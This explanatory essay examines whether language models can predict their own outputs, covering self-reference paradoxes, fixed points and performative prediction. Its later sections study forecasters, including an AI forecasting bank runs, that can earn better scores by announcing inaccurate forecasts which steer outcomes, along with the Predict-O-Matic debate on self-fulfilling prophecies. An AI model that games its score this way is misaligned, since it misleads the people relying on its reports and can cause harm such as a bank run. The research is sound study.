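# Whether AI systems can predict their own answers when the right answer depends on the prediction

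## What a self-prediction test asks

A large language model is a computer program that continues text supplied by a user. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When asked, a model can fluently describe how it would handle a trick question or a user who keeps pushing back. A self-prediction test checks whether such descriptions are accurate. A researcher asks the model what it would output on a prompt, runs the model on that prompt, and compares the prediction with the actual output.

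Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that behavioural tests cover only a small part of the situations a deployed model will meet. Long tasks with tools or several parties are also expensive to stage. A model's own predictions of what it would do could fill some of that gap if they are accurate.

The comparison works only if there is a fact for the prediction to match and making the prediction doesn't change that fact. Both conditions hold for most prompts, but not all. Knowing a little about how a model produces an answer helps explain the exceptions.

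### Tokens, temperature and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters long, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure then draws one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

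*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses an example that begins "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. If the model draws "all", that word joins the input, and the model draws the next word from a new set of probabilities. The text available to the model at any step is its context, which includes whatever it has already written.

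Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score u by the temperature τ before converting the scores to probabilities, so the probability of token i is exp(u_i/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u_j/τ) over all tokens j. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.95 at 0.1. At 100, each of the four words has a probability of 0.25. In the limit as the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text. However, Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

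A model often has no single answer that it would give, so a researcher has to decide what to count: the answer from one run at temperature zero, the most common answer over several runs, or the share of runs in which some feature appears.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on additional data. It changes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns a context into probabilities. Prompting changes only the context. A self-prediction can interfere with the predicted behaviour through either the weights or the context.

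### From a prediction to a score

An item is one test question together with the rule that decides which answer is correct. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) contains a simple one. The prompt shows the model a question and tells it to name the first, second or third word it would output if it answered the question normally at temperature 0. The model must reply with a single word, without reasoning step by step. Its reply is correct if it matches the word in that position when the model does answer normally, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

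The correct answer to a self-prediction question is the model's object-level behaviour, meaning what the model outputs on the prompt that the prediction is about. Two models can therefore have different correct answers to the same question. To find the correct answer, a researcher runs the model on that prompt in a separate context, a fresh run that contains neither the prediction nor the request for it.

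*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) describes a test of two strong models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem. The researchers then inserted a short misleading statement into the problem, and GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs, while Gemini did so in all ten. In a separate query, they asked each model whether the edit would change its final answer, and both predicted that it would not.

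In other items, the model predicts a rate. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 0.92 probability that its code for a small programming task would call one of a list of built-in functions. The code did so in one of five runs. Zeng and colleagues score such an item as 1 minus the squared error, which here is about 0.48. Five runs is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the miss, because a true rate of 0.92 would produce a result that low about once in five thousand tries.

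Raw agreement between prediction and behaviour can greatly overstate how well a model predicts itself. If edits change a model's answer on only 5% of items, the model can score 95% by predicting "no change" for every item. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a baseline predictor. For items with a fixed list of options, they use the most-common-answer baseline, which always guesses the model's most frequent behaviour. A skill of zero means that the model did no better than the baseline.

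A positive skill does not show where the information came from. Zeng and colleagues count any agreement as success, whether the model drew on its internal states, on cues in the prompt or on general knowledge of how language models behave. Others, including Lindsey (2026) in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, require more than agreement before they use the word "introspection".

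### The answer map

In all of these examples, the correct answer is the same whatever the model predicts. When the correct answer depends on the prediction, the item can be described by its answer map, a function f that takes each answer a the model could give to the answer f(a) that would then be correct. The model is right exactly when its answer is a fixed point of the map, meaning that f(a) = a.

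For an ordinary question, the map from the model's answer to the right answer is constant. The capital of France is Paris whether the model answers "Paris" or "Lyon", so "Paris" is the only fixed point.

With two options, there are only four maps from the answer given to the correct answer, since either answer can make either option correct. The items below illustrate each map with letter counts. "Odd" has three letters and "even" has four, and every item ends with the question of whether the result is odd or even.

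| Instruction | Correct if the model answers "odd" | Correct if the model answers "even" | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in your answer and double the number | even | even | "even" |
| Count the letters in your answer, double the number and add one | odd | odd | "odd" |
| Count the letters in your answer | odd | even | both |
| Count the letters in your answer and add one | even | odd | neither |

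The first two items mention the model's answer, but their maps are constant, so they behave like ordinary questions. The map for the plain count sends each answer to itself, which makes the item self-confirming, meaning that more than one answer would be correct if given. Adding one to the count makes the map swap the answers. The item is then self-defeating, because the map has no fixed point and every answer is wrong.

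These four maps from the answer given to the correct answer are the only ones possible for a yes/no question. The correct answer depends on the answer given in only two of them, and one of those makes both answers right while the other makes both wrong. A yes/no question of this kind therefore never has exactly one right answer. Its score is useless as a measure of self-knowledge, because random guessing would score the same as a model with perfect insight into itself.

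An item's wording is a poor guide to which map it has. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a collection of sentences that refer to themselves, includes the question "Is there an answer that follows this question?" with the endings "Yes" and "No". "Yes" is correct whichever ending is given, because "No" is also an answer that follows the question. The map is therefore constant, although the wording suggests a paradox.

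With a third option, a question can have exactly one self-consistent answer even though the correct answer depends on the answer given. Take the question "How many letters does your answer have: three, four or five?" The word "three" has five letters, so a model that answers "three" should have answered "five". The word "five" has four letters, so a model that answers "five" should have answered "four". The word "four" has four letters, so a model that answers "four" is correct.

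With three options there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible maps. In a map with no fixed point, each answer leads to one of the other two, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of these. In a map with exactly one, the fixed point can be any of the three answers, and each remaining answer can lead to either of the two answers other than itself, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. Three of those 12 are the constant maps, and the other nine are dependent. Of the other seven maps, six have two fixed points, and the one that sends every answer to itself has three. By the same reasoning, n options give (n − 1)^n maps with no fixed point and n(n − 1)^(n−1) with exactly one.

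| Options | All maps | No right answer | One right answer, constant key | One right answer, dependent key | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 256 | 81 | 4 | 104 | 67 |

These counts of maps don't give the odds that a test writer will happen on a particular kind. They do show that the zero in the top row occurs only with two options, so an item isn't necessarily ruined just because its right answer depends on the answer given.

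### How a key comes to depend on the answer

A dependent key can arise through the question, through the context or through training, and the remedies differ.

A question can make the right answer depend on the prediction by referring to the answer the model is giving, as the letter-counting items do. Thrush and colleagues have many sentences of this type for a model to complete. One begins "The penultimate word in this sentence is". The correct one-word ending is always "is", because adding any single word makes "is" the penultimate word. A model that forgets to count its own answer may be tempted by "sentence", the penultimate word of the unfinished sentence. Another item begins "The last word you will read before the period is", which any single word would complete truthfully. Thrush and colleagues therefore offer only two endings, 'actually "dog"', which makes the sentence true, and 'not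 "dog"', which makes it false.

Free-form answers allow more self-reference. Artificial Analysis' *Basis Eval* includes the prompt "How many words are there in your response to this prompt". One model correctly answered "This response contains five words." Another answered "Four.", which is one word long. "One." would also have been correct, so the item is self-confirming. Because correct answers can give different numbers, a grader can mark each response by counting its words but can't use an answer key with a single number. A separate context doesn't help with items like these because the answer is itself the object-level behaviour, so there is no other run to consult.

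Dependence through the context arises when the behaviour comes after the prediction in the same conversation. The model generates each token from everything before it, so the prediction becomes part of the input to the behaviour. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how much an earlier answer can affect a later one. He tested 22 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on 3,600 pairs of yes/no questions about 120 things such as foods, animals and activities. In each conversation he fixed the model's first answer as Yes or No ("Is chess a sport?") and then asked a different question about the same thing ("Is chess physically demanding?"). The two versions of a conversation differed only in the token for the first answer, so that token had to cause any difference in the second answer.

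The first answer shifted the odds of the second, and not always towards agreement. In one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing the standing instructions reversed the sign of the internal mechanism behind this effect. A tester who leaves predictions in the context therefore can't assume that they shift behaviour in a known direction, or simply subtract the shift afterwards. Armstrong's questions concern chess and politicians, so extending the finding to a model's predictions about its own behaviour requires a small inference. A shift in the odds is more likely to change the correct answer when the model's replies are split nearly evenly than when it gives the same reply in 99 runs of 100.

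*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) comes nearer to the case of a model reading about itself. Ten models wrote self-descriptions, and a fresh copy of each model answered 110 two-option questions of preference with its own description in front of it. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, fresh copies matched the originals at 0.979 without the description and 0.918 with it. Unrelated models matched at about 0.89, so adding the description lowered the match more than half of the way to the level of unrelated models. Most of that drop may have little to do with the self, since unrelated prose of the same nominal length changed the models' choices only modestly less on average. Extra text disturbs behaviour whatever it is about, so a separate context has to leave out the request for a prediction as well as the prediction. With both gone, the behaviour can't vary with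 what the model predicted, and the answer map is constant again.

Training is the slowest of these channels, and its effects persist in a fresh run. Fine-tuning a model to predict itself changes the weights that produce both its predictions and its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own measured behaviour and found that the training also changed that behaviour. A model could therefore learn an accurate description of how it behaved before training. They call this a fixed-point problem because the training target stays accurate only if the trained model behaves as the target describes.

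It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict themselves, mostly against labels computed once from the model before training. As a check, they recomputed the labels at intervals from the model in training, and performance did not differ significantly. Their explanation is that their method trains only a small set of added weights, which leaves most of the behaviour intact. This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that the target can change, because in Zeng and colleagues' experiment it did not change enough to affect the score. A researcher can find out which case applies by measuring the behaviour again after training.

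## The question "Will you answer no to this question?"

Suppose a model must reply to this question with only "yes" or "no". If it replies "no", it has answered no, so the correct answer was "yes". If it replies "yes", it has said that it will answer no, but it hasn't, so the correct answer was "no". The answer map therefore swaps the two options, which makes the item self-defeating.

The question "Will you answer yes to this question?" is self-confirming, because "yes" is true if the model replies "yes" and "no" is true if it replies "no". Every model therefore passes this question and fails "Will you answer no to this question?", regardless of how well it can predict its own answers.

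### Ways out

A model can break the format by declining to answer. It then hasn't answered no, so the correct answer is "no", which the model didn't give. Refusal therefore doesn't add a fixed point to the answer map, and the researcher has to decide how to score it. If refusals count as wrong, every model scores zero, as before. If the researcher excludes them, only false replies remain. If they count as right, the item rewards models that refuse because of the paradox, but also models that refuse every question.

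A third option such as "neither" needs a definition. If it means that neither "yes" nor "no" would be a true reply, then "neither" is correct for every model, and the item becomes an ordinary logic question that tests reasoning but not self-knowledge. A model could also reply "Nope", which is true if "answer no" means outputting the exact word "no", because the model denies that it will output the word and then doesn't. If "answer no" means giving any negative reply, "Nope" is false for the same reason "no" is.

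Choosing the word at random doesn't help either, since both words are false. Randomness can corrupt the scoring, though, if the researcher takes the correct answer from an earlier run. Suppose that the model replies "no" with probability p. The researcher runs it once, sees "no" and records "yes" as the correct answer, or sees "yes" and records "no". The model then gets the mark whenever its scored reply differs from its earlier one, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). A model that always replies "no" scores 0%, one that does so nine times in ten scores 18%, and one that replies "no" half the time scores 50%. The scoring rewards inconsistency. (Asking for a probability instead of a word is a different problem, because a probability can be self-consistent where neither word is.)

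Many models can write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. Such a model may work out that "yes" and "no" would both be false, but it still has to end on one of them. It can write "I am about to output 'no', and that will be false" and then output "no". The model has correctly predicted its own output, but a researcher who scores only the last word records a failure. The prediction isn't strong evidence of self-knowledge, because the prediction was in the context when the model produced the last word and may have caused it.

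### Unanswerable questions in a logic puzzle

Logicians have found a use for questions that nobody can answer truthfully. In 1996 George Boolos published what he called the hardest logic puzzle ever. It involves three gods. One always tells the truth, one always lies, and one does either at random. The solver must identify them by asking three yes/no questions, each put to a single god. The gods answer "da" or "ja", and the solver doesn't know which word means yes.

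Rabern and Rabern (2008), in *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*, use two kinds of question about a god's own answers. One kind asks what the god would say to a different question, such as "If I asked you whether B is random, would you say 'ja'?" If either the truth-teller or the liar answers "ja", B is random. This works for the liar because he lies about what his lie would be, and the two lies cancel. The god has to predict his own answer, but the question has a definite answer because the prediction is about his reply to a different question.

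The other kind of question asks a god whether he will answer that same question with the word that means no. The truth-teller can't reply, and in Rabern and Rabern's version his head explodes. The liar can give either word, since both would be false, so an explosion identifies the truth-teller.

The possibility of an explosion also lets one question separate three cases instead of two. Three gods can stand in six orders, which is too many for two yes/no questions to separate, since they have four possible outcomes. If each question can also end in an explosion, there are up to nine. Rabern and Rabern demonstrate this on an easier puzzle, in which three truthful gods named Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus answer in English. The solver asks god A whether at least one of two things is true: that B is Eurus, or that B is Zephyr and A will answer "no" to this question.

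- If B is Eurus, A says "yes".
- If B is Aeolus, both parts are false and A says "no".
- If B is Zephyr, all that remains is whether A will answer "no", and A's head explodes.

One ordinary question then determines the other two names. The same method solves Boolos's puzzle in two questions, with some extra care over what "this question" refers to.

Rabern and Rabern also proposed a harder puzzle, in which the random god picks his word by chance. Uzquiano solved it in two questions in 2010 and devised an even harder one. In *Why the Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever Cannot Be Solved in Less than Three Questions*, Wheeler and Barahona solved Uzquiano's puzzle in three questions and proved that two are not enough.

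The rules determine whether an explosion is a legitimate outcome. *Boolos' Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever in its purest form* (2018) rejects the shorter solutions to the original puzzle because Boolos stipulated that the gods answer all questions. A test writer must similarly decide whether a model may refuse to answer. Even if refusals are allowed, they are less informative than an exploding head. The truth-telling god fails to answer only when he cannot answer truthfully, whereas a language model can give a false answer, and it may refuse because it tends to decline odd requests.

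### What a silent observer can predict

An observer can predict the model's reply despite the paradox. If a model has replied "no" in 99 of 100 runs, an observer who writes down "no" before the next run, without showing it to the model, will very probably be right.

The model can predict its answer to this question too, as long as the prediction and the answer come in different runs. A researcher can quote the question and ask which word the model would output if it had to answer with "yes" or "no". If the model answers "no" when asked the question itself in a separate run, "no" is the correct prediction. A model can pass this version every time while always failing the original, with the same knowledge of itself, so failure on the original is no evidence of poor self-knowledge.

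MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, found the same difference between observer and subject in human choices. He imagined a scientist who can calculate what a man's brain is about to do and writes down the result. If the man reads a description of his own breathing, his breathing may change. The scientist can allow for that effect and find a description that will be correct once the man has read it, which is a fixed point in the terms used for test items.

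MacKay argued that no such adjustment is possible when the paper describes the part of the brain that takes in the description, because believing the paper would change the state it describes. The description is valid for the scientist while it stays secret, but the man would be wrong to believe it. MacKay called it "logically indeterminate" for the man, and in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) he wrote that such statements differ in truth-value for the agent and for onlookers.

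His argument is about detailed descriptions of a brain state. A bare prediction of what someone will choose can still come true after they read it, for instance if they don't mind making that choice. It is certain to fail only if they are determined to do the opposite.

### Devices and people that defy predictions

A machine can defy a prediction without having a will of its own. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that receives a prediction of which light it will flash, red or green, and then flashes the other one. The box is easy to build and involves no randomness. A predictor that has to reveal its forecast to the box will be wrong however much computing power it has, because the forecast helps cause the flash. An onlooker who sees the forecast can predict the flash by choosing the other color, as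 long as they don't reveal their own prediction to the box.

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) gives a design for a laboratory version of this question. A controller runs a prediction program on a description of the experiment it is steering. The program forecasts which of two detectors will register a photon, and the controller adjusts the apparatus so that the other one does, which makes the forecast wrong every time. The failure comes from self-reference, not quantum chance, and classical computing would be enough to produce it. The paper's remedy is to stop the forecast from affecting the result of the same run. The system may still log its own description or use it to set up later runs. In a self-prediction test, using a separate context for the prediction has the same effect.

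Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that a person can defy a prediction without ever hearing it. Suppose a chooser wants to prove a predictor wrong, has all the predictor's information, and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that the chooser would turn left, the chooser could work that out and turn right, so the information can't yield a correct prediction. Scriven granted that this doesn't apply to people with no wish to defy the predictor. When left and right are the only options, a chooser also can't defy both an observer who predicts left and another who predicts right.

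Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven had assumed without argument that both sides can finish their calculations. The predictor has to allow for everything the chooser will calculate, and the chooser has to reproduce everything the predictor calculates. The more computing one side does, the more the other needs, so it may be impossible for both to finish. Lewis and Richardson accepted that every predictor could meet some chooser it can't predict, but denied that this shows there is a single chooser whom no predictor could predict.

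Their objection doesn't apply to Ismael's box, which is given the forecast and doesn't have to calculate it. It also doesn't let a model answer the yes/no question correctly. The model's reply is both the forecast and the behaviour being forecast, so extra computing time doesn't help.

### Lloyd's general argument

The question is worded so that any model that answers yes or no is wrong. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) uses a related argument to show that no general method can predict every decision, even when the decisions are deterministic.

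Lloyd considers "deciders", meaning any system that reaches yes-or-no decisions by a process that a computer could simulate. Each decider has a number, and so does each decision problem. A table can then list what every decider does on every problem, including cases in which it runs for ever without an answer. A universal predictor would be a program that can work out any entry. The corner of such a table might look like this:

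| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | no answer |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **no answer** |
| Contrarian | no | yes | yes |

If a universal predictor existed, anyone could use it to build the contrarian in the last row. On problem 1, the contrarian looks up decider 1's answer and gives the opposite. On problem 2, it gives the opposite of decider 2's answer, and so on down the diagonal. Where the diagonal entry is "no answer", it answers "yes".

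The contrarian is a decider, so it must have a number, g, and a row in the table. On problem g, it looks up what decider g does and does the opposite. But decider g is the contrarian, so it would have to do the opposite of what it does. That is impossible, so the universal predictor can't exist. In *Uncomputability and free will*, Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) write out a similar program for an agent that falsifies any prediction about itself. They conclude that a predictor that never errs would have to run forever on that agent.

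This result relies on deciders that may never stop. A language model with a limit on its output always stops, so running it shows what it outputs. Lloyd accepts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that uncomputability often matters less in practice than the amount of computation a task takes, and gives a second version of the result with a deadline.

In that version each decider has at most T steps, where T depends on the lengths of the decider's description and of the problem. A decider that hasn't answered by the deadline is counted as answering "no". Every entry in the table is now computable, because a predictor can run the decider until the deadline and read the result. But if a general predictor could also always finish within T steps, a contrarian built from it would meet the deadline too, since reversing an answer takes almost no extra work. The contrarian would then have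 a row in the table and contradict its own entry. Any general predictor must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider does. For the contrarian's own task, on the order of T² steps is enough.

Lloyd extends both versions to deciders that can answer questions about themselves. He gives each decider a second input, which can hold a description of any decider, including itself. Without a deadline, such a decider must sometimes fail to answer questions about its future decisions. With a deadline, any general method of answering these questions sometimes takes longer than making the decisions.

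These worst-case results rule out a method that works for every decider on every problem, but they don't show that any particular decision is hard to predict. For example, a decider that counts to a million and then always says "no" needs more than a million steps, but someone who has read its program can predict the answer at once. In his summary, Lloyd goes further than his proof by stating, without a "sometimes", that a decider takes longer to simulate its decision than to make it.

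Lloyd's own lunches are a counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

A language model's behaviour can be just as regular, and Lloyd's theorems do not rule out the model predicting it. The time-limited version matters most when a researcher asks the model to predict, immediately and in one word, an answer it would normally reach after thousands of tokens of reasoning. The model then has much less computation for the prediction than for the behaviour, and it may fail for that reason alone unless the answer follows a pattern it can recognise without the reasoning.

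## Forecasts that change what they forecast

If a model can reply only "yes" or "no", either reply to "Will you answer no?" is wrong. When a forecast affects its own outcome, allowing probabilities can make a correct forecast possible. For example, a contrary person who is told they will do something with probability p might do it with probability 1 − p. Announcing 0 makes the act certain and announcing 1 rules it out, so both forecasts are wrong. Announcing 0.5 makes the probability 0.5, so that forecast is right.

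The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). Traffic reports have the same problem. If a service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it, which can make the prediction wrong.

### When an accurate forecast exists

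The reply to Morgenstern came in 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction would still come true after people had reacted to it.

Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some supporters stay at home if victory looks safe, so each point above 50% in the published forecast lowers the candidate's vote by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 55% then produces a vote of 54%, and a forecast of 54% produces 54.2%. A forecast of about 54.17% matches the vote it produces.

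Let R(p) be the outcome, between 0 and 1, that follows when someone publishes the forecast p. The general argument requires only that R be continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. At p = 0 the outcome can't be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be above it, so the difference R(p) − p starts at zero or higher and ends at zero or lower. Because R is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some p. That forecast is accurate, and it is called a fixed point of R. Simon's version uses a pencil and a square with its diagonal drawn in. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, must touch the diagonal.

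The proof doesn't show which number a forecaster should publish. Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that to work this out, the forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief has its own accurate forecast, and the forecaster may never find the right one. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

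There can also be several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe an AI that forecasts the chance of a bank run for a newspaper. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. In this example, the AI would be accurate if it announced a chance of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Accuracy alone can't determine which of these to publish, although the choice would matter a great deal to the bank's customers.

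### A sharp response and a coin toss

Suppose a person will act if the forecast probability of their acting is below 0.5, and otherwise will not. No forecast is accurate, because the actual probability drops from 1 to 0 at a forecast of 0.5 without ever equaling the forecast. An upward jump does not rule out an accurate forecast. If the person instead acts exactly when the forecast is at least 0.5, forecasts of 0 and 1 are both accurate.

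Randomising can restore accuracy, but only on average. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) does this by mixing two forecasts, one on either side of a jump. For the person above, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between announcing 0.499 and 0.5. The person would then act in half of the cases, and the average forecast would be 0.4995.

The forecasts look worse when the cases are sorted by the exact number announced, because the act always follows 0.499 and never follows 0.5. Perdomo's guarantee covers only checks that vary smoothly with the forecast and so treat the two numbers almost alike. But Perdomo also proves that a learning algorithm can find such mixtures from repeated trials without knowing the response in advance, which is a practical advantage over the 1954 argument.

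The randomness could instead come from the person's behaviour. If the chance of acting fell steadily from 1 at a forecast of 0.49 to 0 at 0.51, the response would be steep but continuous, and a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate. A language model's responses may not be continuous, because the model receives a forecast as text and its responses to "0.49" and "0.50" need not be close.

### How a score can reward the wrong forecast

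A forecaster who wants a good score may have reason to announce an inaccurate forecast even when an accurate one exists. Suppose the chance of an act is 0.3 + 0.5p when the forecaster announces p. The accurate forecast is then 0.6, the solution to p = 0.3 + 0.5p.

A common score is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the act occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second measures how unpredictable the act is, and it shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1.

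| Announced p | True chance q | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A forecast of 1 is inaccurate, since the act then happens only 80% of the time, but it has the lowest expected error. The expected error simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so raising the forecast always improves the score, even beyond 0.6. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that the forecaster gains both from being more accurate and from making the outcome more predictable.

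Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who can't affect the event gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecaster can't affect the event, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when experts can affect the event, proper rules can reward them for manipulating the world through their yes/no forecasts.

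Oesterheld and colleagues found that switching to another standard rule doesn't help in general. They proved that for every strictly proper rule, the outcome's probability can depend on the forecast in such a way that only one forecast is accurate and some inaccurate forecast scores higher. This can happen even when changing the forecast changes the probability by a smaller amount, as in the example, where raising the forecast by 0.1 raises the chance by only 0.05. Under fairly mild assumptions about how responses vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

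The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. If the chance is 0.48 + 0.2p, the accurate forecast is still 0.6, but the best-scoring one is about 0.633, which produces a true chance of 0.607. This exaggeration reduces the expected squared error by less than 0.001. Influence is stronger in the bank example, where announcing that a run is certain makes its chance 0.946 and gives an expected squared error of 0.054. The accurate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both give 0.09, so they score worse than the false announcement.

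With only two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accuracy, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the outcome responds to the forecast. Such a rule makes the stakes very uneven, which Oesterheld and colleagues compare to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, scored by squared error, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10.

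Unlike an election forecaster, a researcher testing a language model can run it many times after the same announcement and compare the forecast with the share of runs in which the act occurred. Zeng and colleagues make this kind of comparison for rates. Averaging over n runs divides the q(1 − q) term by n, which removes most of the reward for making the act predictable. With five runs, the best forecast in the main example falls from 1 to 0.65, at which the true chance is 0.625. Measuring the behaviour in a separate context removes the problem altogether.

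### Learning and steering

Machine-learning researchers call forecasts that influence their own targets performative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways such a forecaster can improve its score. It can learn, by fitting the world as it currently is, or steer, by moving the world to where it is easier to predict. In the main example, raising the forecast from 0.6 to 1 fails as learning, because the expected error would rise from 0.24 to 0.40 if the chance stayed at 0.6. But announcing the new forecast moves the chance to 0.8, which brings the expected error down to 0.20, below the original 0.24.

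The training method determines whether a system gets credit for steering. Suppose that after each announcement the trainer measures the resulting chance and makes that the next forecast. Starting from 0, the forecasts run 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, 0.5625 and so on towards 0.6. Each update treats the latest chance as given, and the process settles on the accurate forecast. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study training of this kind, in which the calculation of each update ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. A trainer who instead tried out forecasts and kept whichever scored best would end at 1. (With the person who acts exactly when the forecast is below one half, the first method never settles, and the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1.)

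Steering the outcome isn't always the worse result. In one of Perdomo's examples, the chance of an event is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5, and 0.01 below it for higher ones. Mixing forecasts of 0.5 and a slightly higher number is accurate on average, but the expected squared error is about 0.25, essentially the worst possible. Announcing 0 or 1 misses the true chance by only 0.01 and has an expected squared error of 0.01. A forecast of 1 is far more informative than forecasts near 0.5, which give almost no information about what will happen, but only because the forecaster has made the event nearly certain, and somebody may not have wanted it to happen.

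### The Predict-O-Matic debate

In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a story about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine that only makes predictions. People act on its forecasts, which raises the question of whether a system trained only to be right would start making self-fulfilling prophecies.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, thought that it wouldn't do so by default, and offered the prize for a clear account of what could go wrong. Maxwell argued that a learning program treats data about itself like any other data, without recognizing that one of the machines in the data is itself. Maxwell also argued that the program can't take its own forecast into account while still working it out, because that would require time travel.

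Evan Hubinger disagreed because training tends to favour simple models. If the data forces a predictor to model itself, it holds the same information twice, in the machinery that makes predictions and in its model of the world. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and the predictor would then in effect treat the machine in that model as itself. Maxwell answered that having a brain doesn't make anyone a neuroscientist. Hubinger replied that people have very good models of themselves without knowing how their brains work.

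Lukas Finnveden's objection doesn't depend on how a predictor comes to model itself. Training keeps whatever lowers the error, so if the predictor's forecasts affect the outcomes it is later scored on, training will favour versions that find self-fulfilling forecasts. Finnveden agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if the predictor's trainers used only data it couldn't affect and then stopped training it.

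Demski added that self-fulfilling forecasts can emerge without anyone searching for them. If a user often does what the machine predicts, the user's behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its next forecasts are even easier to follow.

Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, accepted that a machine with no self-awareness could drift in this way. This could happen if its operators kept asking the same question while it received news of its previous answer and people's responses, until the answer stopped changing. Two such machines could also drift if they received each other's forecasts. As a remedy, Maxwell suggested asking for a forecast of what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast. Using a separate context achieves the same thing by experiment, without relying on the model to imagine the situation correctly.

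Finnveden's distinction between data the machine can affect and data it can't seems the most useful part of the exchange. Language models first train on text that already exists, which their predictions can't alter. Later training often rewards a model for the results of its own outputs, so its predictions can affect the data it learns from. The scoring results of 2023 also suggest that the debate focused on the wrong kind of forecast. A system rewarded for its score after its forecast has taken effect won't generally settle on one that comes exactly true. In the main example, it would announce 1 and be right 80% of the time.

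### Predicting and deciding

Suppose a researcher asks a model which number from 1 to 10 it will pick, and the model writes "I will pick 7". The researcher then asks for the number in the same conversation, and the model writes "7". The prediction was correct, but it may have determined the answer instead of reporting a tendency the model already had. If the model would have repeated whichever number it predicted, the question is self-confirming, and a model with no information about its own tendencies would get full marks.

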